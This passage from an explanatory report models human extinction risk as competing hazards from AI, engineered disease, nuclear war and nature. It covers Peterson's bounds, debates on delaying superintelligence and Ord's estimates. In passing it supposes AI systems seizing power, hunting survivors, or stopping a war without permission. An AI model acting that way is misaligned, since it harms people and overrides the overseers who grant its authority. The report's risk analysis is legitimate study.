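with a = b = 0.001, c = 0.000001 and time in years. If c were zero, the sources would be independent. Because c is positive, humanity is less likely to escape both than independence would imply, so futures that are safe from one source tend to be more exposed to the other.

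Each source's cause-specific hazard at time t is 0.001 + 0.000001t, which doubles over the first 1,000 years. An observer who assumed independence would think each source was becoming more dangerous, although each would have a constant hazard of 0.001 if it were the only source. The next table compares the true model with the independent model that fits the same record.

| Probability of survival | 100 years | 1,000 years |
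|---|---|---|
| Both sources present, either model | 81% | 5% |
| One source removed, dependent model | 90.5% | 37% |
| One source removed, independent model | 90.0% | 22% |

Over 1,000 years, removing one source gains 32 points in the dependent model and 17 in the independent one. Over a century, the models differ by only half a point. No amount of data on first failures could show which model is right.

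Tsiatis chose stronger dependence for one of his own cases, with a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1 in arbitrary units of time. By time 10, the true chance of surviving the first cause alone is 37%, but the independent model gives about 0.25%. He warns researchers against treating a model's fit to the recorded deaths as support for its assumption of independence, because an independent model can be built to match the record however strongly the causes are related.

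The problem affects assessments of medical progress. President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971, but the age-adjusted cancer death rate was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s. Over the same period, deaths from cardiovascular disease fell sharply. *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* argues that this fall may partly explain the apparent lack of progress against cancer. Smoking, obesity and heavy drinking contribute to both diseases, as Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006) point out in a supplement to the paper, so some of the people saved by better heart treatment were especially likely to get cancer.

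### Peterson's bounds

The record does set some limits. Peterson (1976), in *Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions*, worked out the range of survival probabilities that are consistent with a given set of first failures. In terms of extinction, the bounds are

cumulative incidence of k ≤ net probability of k ≤ total risk

The net probability for source k is at least its incidence, because if k ends humanity by a given date, it would also have done so alone. It is at most the total risk, because if humanity survives every source, it has survived k. The value between these bounds is uncertain because another source may act first, and nobody can then observe whether k would have ended humanity by that date.

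In the running example, the net probability could be anywhere from 9.3% to 13.1% for AI and from 2.8% to 13.1% for disease. With the hazards ten times as high, the range for disease is 16% to 75%, which is too wide to be of much use.

The same reasoning limits the benefit of removing a source. The benefit can be zero, if the other sources would have ended humanity in the same futures by the same date, and it cannot exceed the source's incidence, which is 9.33 points for AI. Assuming independence gives 9.14 points, close to that maximum. People who use independent models to argue for work on one source are therefore making a fairly generous assumption about what that work will achieve.

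Peterson's bounds and Ord's check both assume that removing one source does not change when another would strike. The example in which nuclear war weakens hospitals violates this assumption. Removing nuclear war there gained 2.8 points, although its incidence was only about 0.9%. The upper limit on the benefit of removing a source fails whenever that source does part of its damage by making others worse.

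Heckman and Honoré (1989) proved that dependence between causes of death can become measurable if patients differ in known ways, such as blood pressure or smoking, that change the risk of each cause by different amounts. These differences must cover a wide range and affect the hazards in a fairly simple way. Volf describes how researchers who already know the form of the dependence can use it to recover each cause's net probability, but he calls such knowledge unrealistic.

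Humanity is a single case, and it has not gone extinct. Its survival so far is evidence against a very high total hazard, but we cannot use it to divide that hazard between sources, because any division with the same total makes survival equally likely. It also gives no information about whether the source that comes first tends to be followed by others. Under the theorem, even knowing the date and cause of extinction for a thousand civilisations would not be enough to determine this.

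Claims about dependence between extinction risks therefore need evidence about how the dangers work. Tsiatis quotes the statistician Chin Long Chiang, who wanted to know whether people with heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia than people without it. A similar question about humanity is whether epidemics kill more people after wars or famines. These disasters usually leave survivors, so historians can compare many cases. But the comparison would provide little evidence about a pathogen designed to leave no survivors, or about AI.

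### The case against separate sources

Some researchers think that the list of sources is itself the problem. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that research on existential risk concentrates too much on single spectacular events that could kill everyone. They think that slower and duller paths may be more likely. Their alternative comes from the study of natural disasters:

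existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard in this formula is an external danger, such as an earthquake, not a probability per unit of time. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, such as buildings that would collapse in a quake. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as the location of those buildings in an earthquake zone. On this view, a minor shock can start a collapse if it hits a system at its weakest point.

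They classify vulnerabilities by origin. Some are part of being human, such as the need for regular food. Others result from omission, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids, or from negligence, such as worldwide reliance on a few uniform crops that an engineered disease could destroy. Governments create some on purpose. For example, nuclear forces that can launch on a warning of attack deter enemies more strongly but make an accidental war more likely.

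Liu and colleagues accept that some dangers could end humanity on their own, and that vulnerability hardly matters for the most extreme of these, such as a physics experiment that made the region around Earth uninhabitable. They argue that such a danger is sufficient for extinction but not necessary, so a society that had dealt with every danger on the usual list might still not be safe.

Deogin (2022), in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, makes a similar argument against dividing the subject into separate causes. One of Deogin's scenarios can be set out in steps:

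1. A very deadly disease appears. It is able to spread across the world only because of international trade.
2. Governments reduce transport in response.
3. The cuts in transport combine with the effects of climate change to cause major famines.
4. Disease and famine together bring about collapse and then extinction, although neither would have done so alone.

Under the four-source scheme, this extinction would probably count as biological, but a vaccine is only one of the things that could have prevented it. Larger food stocks, a plan to keep grain ships moving during a quarantine, or slower warming might also have done so. Deogin argues that distinguishing direct from indirect risks does not help here, since neither the disease nor the famine is *the* direct risk. Taken literally, the distinction would also make a rock the direct risk if the last survivor of a nuclear war tripped over it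 and died.

Deogin also argues on these grounds that climate change is a serious danger. Ord had argued that a single disaster is more likely than several at once. According to Deogin, the paper "Climate Endgame" replies that climate change could cause food, water and the economy to fail together, and that these failures could reinforce one another. Both claims can be true, because independent disasters rarely coincide but a common cause makes coincidence more likely.

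Deogin's own research deals with what the risk researcher Seth Baum calls a *double catastrophe*. Governments might cool the planet by adding reflective particles to the upper atmosphere. If a war or a pandemic then stopped the programme, the warming it had masked would appear quickly, and the survivors of the first disaster would face a second. But if the first disaster is a nuclear war, its smoke cools the planet while the end of the programme warms it. Deogin thinks the programme would probably moderate the war's effects slightly, so we cannot assume that interactions always increase the danger.

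John Halstead, who wrote a long report on climate risk, disputes Deogin's estimate of the danger from climate change. He says that researchers who add up the effects on farming, sea level and so on find losses of roughly 1% to 5% of output compared with a world without climate change, and that living standards still rise. Deogin doubts that such sums capture how failures spread from one system to another. They also disagree about the burden of proof. Deogin thinks that ruling out a contribution to existential risk needs stronger evidence than calling one plausible, while Halstead wants to know how the catastrophe would happen. Deogin's standard makes it hard to exclude anything, which is a serious drawback for anyone who has to choose between dangers.

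### Hazards that depend on risk factors

A defender of competing-risks models can reply that they never required the sources to be unrelated. Let Z(t) stand for the state of the world at time t, including whether the great powers are at war, how much food is in storage and how well hospitals work. Each cause-specific hazard can depend on this state:

h_k(t) = h_k(t, Z(t))

To calculate the probability of survival, the modeller computes exp(−H) for each possible history of Z, where H is the total cumulative hazard along that history, and averages the results.

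All four relations fit into this formula. Fragility is a fixed part of Z that nobody can observe. A common shock is a sudden change in Z that raises several hazards at once. A nuclear war that leaves survivors changes Z, which raises the biological hazard. In a compound catastrophe, Z includes the world's incomplete recovery from the last disaster. Deogin's scenario also fits, since the chance that an epidemic ends humanity depends on food and transport at the time.

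The mathematics can therefore include interaction, but the critics are still right about a good deal. Interaction makes a source's probability an even poorer guide to the value of working on it, because part of the danger may come from a state of the world that also affects other sources. The contributions of risk factors also need not add up to the total. If an extinction needed both a war and a famine, preventing either would have prevented it, so the whole extinction can be attributed to each.

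A model with constant hazards needs one number for each source. A model whose hazards depend on the state of the world needs a hazard for each source in every state, as well as the probability of moving from each state to the others. With four sources and ten conditions that can each be present or absent, there are 4,096 hazards to estimate. Almost any story about human extinction can be written in this form, so the fact that a story fits is no evidence for it.

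In his response to Deogin, Ord welcomed both approaches but said that he starts with the simplest model and adds complexity only to repair an obvious fault. He argued that simple models produce clear results that other people can check, whereas complex ones often improve their builder's intuitions but are harder to communicate. He was content to wait for important results from those who prefer complex models.

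*A critique of The Precipice* recommends less forecasting and more resilience, meaning the ability to withstand disasters and recover from them. Supplies of food, water, medicine and shelter would help after many kinds of disaster, including unforeseen ones, but would do little against an AI system that set out to find and kill every survivor. If resilience halved the biological, nuclear and natural hazards in the running example, the total hazard would fall by as much as if AI's hazard were cut by a fifth. The four readers suggest building resilience to an acceptable level and then working on particular risks.

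Haydn Belfield answered Ord's request for results with an example from Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson's research on whether island nations could survive a global catastrophe. New Zealand produces plenty of food but relies on road transport to distribute it, and has closed its only oil refinery. Belfield doubts that studying one danger at a time would have revealed this, and thinks a government could act on it.

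## Models in which advanced AI changes the other hazards

Advanced AI could change the hazards from disease, nuclear war and nature in either direction. It might detect epidemics early and help governments avoid war, or it might help people design pathogens and make war more likely. A hazard multiplier, m, adds this effect to the model:

h(t) = h_AI(t) + m(t) × [h_bio(t) + h_nuc(t) + h_nat(t)]

Here h_AI is the hazard from AI itself, and the hazards in brackets are those the world would face without advanced AI. Until advanced AI arrives, m is 1. Afterwards, m is 0 if AI eliminates the other hazards, 1 if it does not change them and 3 if it triples them.

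A single m averages AI's effects on the three sources. Suppose that, in the running example, AI tripled the biological hazard, left the nuclear hazard alone and removed the natural hazard. The sum of the three hazards would rise from 0.000401 to 0.001 a year, so m would be about 2.5. An AI that only stopped asteroids and supervolcanoes would lower m only from 1 to 0.998, because the natural hazard is so small.

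### State risk and transition risk

A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, while a transition risk arises once, during a change from one condition to another. A nuclear standoff is a state risk, so twenty years of it are about twice as dangerous as ten. Building the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, is mainly a transition risk. The danger comes when the system starts operating, and delaying that by a year does not by itself increase the danger.

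To study timing, we can replace AI's yearly hazard in the running example with a single 10% risk of extinction on the day advanced AI arrives. Let p be that risk, b the sum of the other hazards before AI, and A the date of arrival. The probability of surviving to a later date t is then

S(t) = exp(−bA) × (1 − p) × exp(−mb(t − A))

The three factors are the chances of surviving the wait, the transition and the years that follow.

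### Order of arrival

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the order in which dangerous technologies arrive matters. A superintelligence that worked for humanity could virtually eliminate natural risks, and it might protect people from other new technologies. If it arrived before those technologies, humanity might have to survive only the dangerous transition to superintelligence.

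Suppose that advanced synthetic biology brings a one-time extinction risk of 5%, and the transition to advanced AI brings one of 10%. If synthetic biology arrives first, humanity survives both with probability 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. If AI arrives first and removes the biological danger, the probability rises to 90%. If AI arrives first but gives no protection, it is still 85.5%. The advantage of 4.5 percentage points therefore comes entirely from AI's protective effect. Rushing to build AI first would cancel this advantage if it raised the risk from the AI transition to 14.5%.

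*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, an essay by McAleese, raises the same problem and suggests slowing the other technologies instead. This is an example of *differential technological development*, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

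In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann thought that any separation of useful techniques from harmful ones would break down within a decade. Clancy, who quotes him, answers that even a few years of separation could be valuable if transformative AI is close. In the example above, a few years could determine which technology arrives first.

### When a delay pays

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the delay would be ten years. Whether the delay improves humanity's chances of survival depends on how much safer AI becomes in the meantime and on how large the other extinction risks are before and after superintelligence arrives.

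Let D be the length of the delay and p′ the transition risk after it. By the end of the delay, humanity has survived with probability

- (1 − p) × exp(−mbD) if it launched AI at the start
- exp(−bD) × (1 − p′) if it waited and then launched

From then on the two cases face the same hazards, so the later years cancel out. Waiting is better if

p − p′ > (1 − p) × [exp((1 − m)bD) − 1]

When the other hazards are small, the right-hand side is roughly (1 − p)(1 − m)bD. The next table gives the break-even point for a ten-year delay when the transition risk starts at 10%.

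| Other hazards per year | Multiplier after AI | Delay pays if the transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000401 | 0 | falls by more than 0.36 points |
| 0.007 | 0 | falls by more than 6.5 points |
| 0.000401 | 1 | falls at all |
| 0.000401 | 3 | rises by less than 0.72 points |

In the first row, other sources have a 0.4% chance of causing human extinction during the ten-year wait. In one in ten of those cases, humanity would have gone extinct at the transition anyway, so these sources lower the overall chance of survival by 0.36 percentage points. The second row is for a far more dangerous world, where the chance of extinction within a century is about 50% even without AI. In the last row, waiting postpones the tripled hazards, so it improves the chance of survival even if AI becomes slightly more dangerous in the meantime.

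These figures assume that AI is harmless once humanity has survived its arrival. If AI continued to pose a yearly hazard c, the exponent would become (b − mb − c)D. An AI that ended every other danger but posed a continuing hazard of 0.000401 a year would leave humanity no safer than before, so delaying it would not lower the chance of survival.

The same reasoning gives a point at which to stop waiting. Suppose that safety work lowers the transition risk at a proportional rate r. A short further wait then lowers the risk by rp per unit of time and costs (1 − p)(1 − m)b. The two are equal when

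p = (1 − m)b / [r + (1 − m)b]

If m is 0 and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year (r = 0.105), humanity should launch AI when the transition risk falls to 0.38%, which takes 31 years from a starting risk of 10%. If other hazards are 0.007 a year, it should launch after four and a half years, when the risk is 6.2%. A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but does not change the risk at which humanity should launch.

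### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that one decision-maker controls the launch. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a game in which moving first is an advantage. The United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe, although standard investment theory predicts that people facing extreme uncertainty will wait. A country that waits may face its rival's AI, built with whatever precautions the rival took.

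Governments may also use a different value for b, because a government that fears its own defeat or destruction faces a larger background hazard than humanity as a whole. If it set b to 0.007, it would launch once the transition risk fell to 6.2%, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 0.38%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 8% to 6% could then lead that government to launch much too early for everyone else.

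A delay can also make AI more dangerous. McAleese discusses *hardware overhang*, a stock of cheap, powerful computers that builds up before anyone uses it for advanced AI. More groups could then afford to build advanced AI, including some with no safety staff, which raises p′ in the formula.

Nobody knows the value of m, and using an average can mislead. Suppose m is equally likely to be 0 or 3. After 10,000 years, humanity has survived the other hazards in every future where m is 0, but in only about six in a million of those where m is 3, so m is 0 in almost all the futures in which humanity survives that long. People who care mainly about the distant future should therefore use the break-even point for m = 0, even if they think 3 is more likely.

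### McAleese on the value of another year

McAleese applies the distinction between state and transition risk to existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics supply the state risks, which together add about 0.003 percentage points a year. On these figures, a year's delay lowers the transition risk by about 300 times as much as it adds in state risk.

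That comparison slightly understates the case for delay. With a 50% transition risk, half the futures lost to state risks would have ended at the transition anyway, so the gain is about 600 times the loss. Bostrom also judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's discussion of his book, reports an objection based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something prevents almost all life from becoming a civilisation visible across space. If the filter lies ahead of us, humanity may face larger dangers than Bostrom assumed, but it may equally lie in the past, for example in the origin of life.

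McAleese uses Ord's estimates to put the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers besides AI at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that speeding up AI might reduce the total risk if these other risks are larger than the risk from AI.

The break-even formula instead compares how quickly a delay lowers AI's risk with how quickly the other risks build up. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, then with the state risks included, a year's delay needs to lower a 50% transition risk by only about 0.05 percentage points to break even. A reduction of one point a year is more than 20 times that.

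The case for acceleration is stronger when a delay would push superintelligence past the arrival of a particular technology. Suppose advanced synthetic biology would bring a one-time extinction risk of 1 in 30 unless a superintelligence already existed. Delaying superintelligence until after that technology arrived would lower the chance of survival by 1.7 percentage points. That loss would outweigh the benefit of a one-year delay, but not the benefit of a two-year delay.

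One commenter doubted that safety research lowers the risk linearly, since going from 2% to 1% is probably harder than going from 50% to 49%. McAleese replied that diminishing returns might be offset by a growing number of researchers working on systems closer to the final ones, and later added a curve with exponential decline. If the risk falls by 2% of its remaining value each year, it still drops by a full percentage point in the first year, and waiting remains worthwhile for about 120 years, until the risk is 4.3%. The objection therefore barely changes the value of waiting over the next few years. A more serious weakness is that the rate of progress is a guess, not based on any measurement.

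The same commenter questioned the assumption that an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues what people want, would reduce all other risks to almost nothing. McAleese answered that it would do so by definition, because it would be both harmless and powerful enough to deal with the other risks. But such a system could have the power to stop a war without having permission to do so, and another commenter pointed out that governments might go to war against the AI. For the conclusion about delay, though, m = 0 is the cautious assumption, because any higher value makes waiting more attractive.

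### Bostrom on people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for much less delay, considering only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure assumes that their death rate stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

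When safety improves with time, waiting can be better. In the version without discounting, Bostrom's formula tells people to launch once the transition risk has fallen to

p = (μ₀ − μ₁) / (μ₀ + r)

where μ₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), μ₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400) and r is again the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. The next table applies this formula to a starting risk of 50%. The last column uses the earlier formula for the survival of humanity, with other hazards of 0.000401 a year and m = 0.

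| Yearly fall in the remaining transition risk | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 255 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 46 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |

For people alive today, the longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. If progress is very slow, waiting is pointless because they would die before it helped them, and if progress is very fast, AI is soon safe enough. The columns differ because an individual's yearly risk of death in this model is 62 times the yearly risk that humanity ends from causes other than AI. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and McAleese is therefore about what counts as a harm of waiting, which evidence about AI cannot settle.

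When Bostrom adds a preference for earlier benefits to the model, the best wait usually gets longer, but it gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Adding an aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens the wait. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

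In one version, researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another 20%, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. The best plan is then to let the launch date depend on the results instead of fixing it in advance, launching early after repeated passes and delaying for a long time after repeated failures.

The pause itself could be dangerous. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of AGI might spread the ability to make biological weapons, enable swarms of armed drones or raise tensions enough to cause a major war. If these systems multiply the other hazards by a factor a during the pause, then a − m replaces 1 − m in the break-even formula. With a = 3 and m = 0, a ten-year pause in the running example must lower the transition risk by 1.09 points to break even, instead of 0.36. Bostrom finds that doubling people's death rate during the pause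 shortens the best wait only modestly.

He also warns that pauses may go wrong in practice. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He finds it comparatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper expected people to quote it in support of acceleration even though the calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not defend concern for existing people alone as the correct view, and offered it as one part of a more complex view. He had also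 planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left that for future work.

The 97% figure needs particular care because, as Bostrom notes, the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simplest model implies that it would be acceptable to build an AI that was certain to kill 96% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each. His later models add some risk aversion and give more weight to the worst off.

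In a related economic model, from Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Houlden's extension adds the option of pausing to work on safety. In 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the published results on pausing, and said that with the code corrected, pausing is the better choice in some cases.

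### Speeding up science as a whole

Clancy asks the reverse question, whether society should speed up science. His model includes a period of biological danger that begins when science enables people to engineer deadly new viruses. If AI companies later produce defences at a pace that doesn't depend on academic science, faster academic science brings forward the danger but not the defences. In the running example, a tenfold rise in the biological hazard at the start of this period would take it to 0.003 a year. Starting the period a year earlier would then add 0.0027 to the cumulative hazard, nearly seven times the total from all non-AI sources in an ordinary year.

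Clancy weighs this against the gains in health and income. If no catastrophe could end civilisation, accelerating science would be worthwhile as long as the new dangers raised yearly mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points, and the forecasts he uses are well below that. The possibility of extinction makes the answer less clear. His estimate of the yearly extinction risk is 140 times higher with domain experts' forecasts than with generalist superforecasters'. In one version of the model, faster science would not be worthwhile under the experts' forecasts if the future were worth more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is vastly higher under the superforecasters' forecasts, which Clancy leans towards.

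Clancy leaves out the risk from AI itself because AI advances mainly in companies rather than in the universities that the policies he studies would affect. This is reasonable for a question about science funding, but it makes the model less useful for deciding when to build AI, because AI could start or end the biological danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the speed of technological progress as a whole. If the hazard rate at each level of technology is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ, doubling the speed multiplies the danger met at that level by 2^(ζ − 1), because the hazard rate rises by a factor of 2^ζ but the time spent there halves. With pure state risk, ζ is 0 and the danger halves. With ζ = 1, each new technology is equally risky however fast it arrives, so speed makes no difference. With ζ = 2, the danger doubles, as when several experiments are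 more dangerous together than one after another.

In one of their examples, skipping ten years ahead raises humanity's chance of long-term survival from 65% to about 65.7%. The example assumes a balanced acceleration, in which protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones, and they stress that the result does not cover a delay to AI alone. They also find that faster progress can prompt more spending on safety, which may reduce the danger even when ζ is somewhat above 1. This works best for measures that guard against many experiments at once, such as testing sewage for new diseases, and less well for equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

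### How the multiplier changes priorities

Suppose advanced AI arrives in 30 years with a transition risk of 10%. The next table shows the percentage-point increase in the chance of surviving the century if people remove one danger now and keep it away throughout.

| Danger removed | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.8 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| Nuclear | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| AI's transition risk | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.1 |

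If m is 0, work on disease and nuclear war protects humanity only during the 30 years before AI arrives, so a vaccine programme that lasted those 30 years would be as good as a permanent one. If m is 3, the same temporary programme would have about an eighth of the benefit of a permanent one. In that case, people choosing biological defences should prefer those that will still work against AI-assisted attackers.

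A small gain in survival can still be worth a great deal when m is 0, because humanity would then face almost no remaining danger after the transition, as in the time of perils hypothesis. If m stays at 3, humanity can expect to last only 831 years after the transition. Permanently removing the biological hazard then adds about 2,500 years, compared with 7,400 if m is 1, because the tripled nuclear hazard still limits how long humanity lasts. A higher m therefore makes biological work more valuable for surviving this century but less valuable for extending humanity's expected lifetime.

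People can also lower m directly, for example by preventing AI systems from helping anyone design a pathogen. Lowering m from 3 to 1 raises the chance of surviving the century by 4.7 percentage points, about half the gain from eliminating AI's transition risk.

### Counting an AI-assisted pandemic once

Suppose that AI has a constant hazard of 0.001 a year, as in the original running example, and that people using AI raise the biological hazard from 0.0003 to 0.0009. An AI researcher might count the extra 0.0006 as AI risk and report 0.0016. A biosecurity researcher might count it as biological risk and report 0.0009. Adding both reports to the nuclear and natural hazards gives 0.002601 a year, or a 22.9% risk of extinction over the century. The correct total, which counts the extra 0.0006 only once, is 0.002001 a year, or 18.1% over the century.

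*The Economics of p(doom)* models only an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner add that accidents and deliberate misuse would make the total risk from AI even higher. That is true if the total includes every way AI could contribute to extinction, but adding misuse to the AI figure counts the same cases twice unless they are subtracted from the biological or nuclear figure.

The earlier rule for classifying extinctions avoids the problem because a pandemic that people release counts only as biological, and any help they had from AI is included in m. AI's whole influence can be measured as the difference between the total hazard in a world with advanced AI and the total in a world without it, but this difference does not belong in the list of sources. In the example, removing advanced AI would lower the total hazard by 0.0016 a year, and removing the biological danger would lower it by 0.0009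 a year. These reductions overlap by 0.0006 because either change would prevent the AI-assisted pandemics.

Forecasts can also lead to double counting. Someone who estimates the risk of an engineered pandemic by 2100 has probably already allowed for what AI might do by then. Multiplying that estimate by m would count AI's effect twice, so m should apply only to estimates made explicitly for a world without advanced AI.

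## What the natural record and expert forecasts say about each source

Humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on estimates of the extinction risk from natural sources. There is little evidence about the risk from AI, nuclear war and engineered disease beyond the judgement of forecasters, who often disagree by a factor of ten or more.

### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall start from the age of *Homo sapiens*. The fossils of anatomically modern humans found in Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old. If natural causes have a constant hazard μ, the probability of surviving t years is exp(−μt), so a value of μ high enough to make surviving this long very improbable is hard to believe.

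A hazard of 1 in 87,000 a year would give a species a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. A hazard of 1 in 14,000 would give it a chance of about one in a million. The first figure is therefore treated as an upper bound with modest confidence, and the second as a nearly certain upper bound. Dating the species' origin earlier gives stricter bounds.

| Length of record | Yearly hazard with a 10% chance of surviving so long | Yearly hazard with a one-in-a-million chance |
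|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years, from fossils in Ethiopia | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years, from a fossil in Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years, from the origin of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row is the weakest, because a genus can survive the loss of a species. *Homo erectus* died out after more than 1.7 million years, while other members of *Homo* survived.

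These bounds cover all natural sources together, including unknown ones that an estimate built from a list of asteroids, supervolcanoes and so on would miss. Because hazards add, the bound on the total also applies to each natural source. The natural hazard in the running example, one in a million a year, is just below the strictest bound in the table.

### Allowing for luck

Only survivors can study their own past, so a long record might reflect good luck instead of low risk. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suppose that early humans had to reach some further stage, such as writing or science, before anyone could ask the question. In their first model this stage arrives at random, at a constant rate. If it is extremely unlikely in any given year, the likelihood exp(−μt) becomes

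(1 + μt) × exp(−μt)

The near-certain bound then rises from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the modest one from 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000. These are the largest distortions that any rate of arrival can cause, however slow it is.

The correction is small because a species facing a high hazard has little time to develop science. Suppose a species faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year and would need a million years, on average, to develop science. Almost all such species die out first. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would look back on a much shorter history than ours do.

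The argument fails if science needs a fixed amount of time. If it could never arrive in less than 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record would count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also try models in which the rate rises over time or several steps must happen in order. In these models, a hazard of 1 in 14,000 fits our record only if the chance of developing science within the first 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion. They think nobody could be that sure that science would take longer. People in parts of Africa were making advanced tools and art 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so its timing seems to have depended a good deal on circumstances.

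Other species provide a separate check, since their extinctions have little to do with whether humans are here to observe them. Typical estimates for mammals go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. The median hominin species lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. There have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years. These figures are all consistent with the bounds.

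One estimate is that volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 17,000 years, about five times as often as the 1 in 87,000 bound would allow if each one caused human extinction. People in South Africa thrived both before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago, so evidently not every eruption of this size causes extinction.

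### Hazards too new for a record

The method works only for hazards that have stayed constant or fallen. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and applying the same formula and 10% standard to that period rules out only a hazard above 2.8% a year. That hazard would amount to a 94% risk over a century, which few people have ever claimed. The formula can't be applied to AI systems far more capable than people, because people have never lived alongside any.

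Natural disease falls between the two, because travel and cities may have made it more dangerous, but the record still helps in judging estimates of its risk. If the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease is 1 in 1,000, modern conditions must have multiplied the old danger at least 14 times, or 870 times on the strictest bound. Anyone who gives that estimate should be able to explain the increase.

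Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the extinction hazard from nuclear war in 1962 would have been more than four times the most lenient bound on the natural hazard. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is assumed, and 1962 may have been the worst year of the nuclear age, so the comparison shows only that the nuclear hazard could easily exceed the natural one.

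### Ord's estimates

The next table lists Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* (2020), which cover the period to 2120 and include existential catastrophes other than extinction. The right-hand column gives the corresponding cumulative hazards, assuming the estimates are net probabilities.

| Source | Probability | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.1054 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.0339 |
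| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 0.0339 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 0.0202 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| All other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Sum | | 0.1966 |

A cumulative hazard of 0.1966 gives a total risk of 17.8%. If Ord meant his figures as cumulative incidences, they can be added directly, and the total is 19.0%. His stated total is one in six, or 16.7%. The gap is well within his stated uncertainty, since he says each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Changing the AI figure from 10% to 8.7% would bring the 17.8% down to 16.7%. The positive correlation that Ord expects between most dangers would also lower the total.

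The "unforeseen" and "other" rows account for more than a quarter of the cumulative hazard. The "other" row includes nanotechnology, dystopias, radical scientific experiments, aliens, and microbes brought back from other planets. Using only Ord's figures for AI, disease, nuclear war and natural disasters would leave both rows out of the background risk.

The scope of the AI row is also unclear, according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. It may cover only AI systems that seize power for themselves, or it may also include systems that faithfully serve a tyrant and systems that destabilise nuclear strategy. Under this report's classification rules, some of those cases would belong to other sources.

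In a talk four years later, Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, gave no new numbers, because his estimates are mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and none had moved that far. He did give directions:

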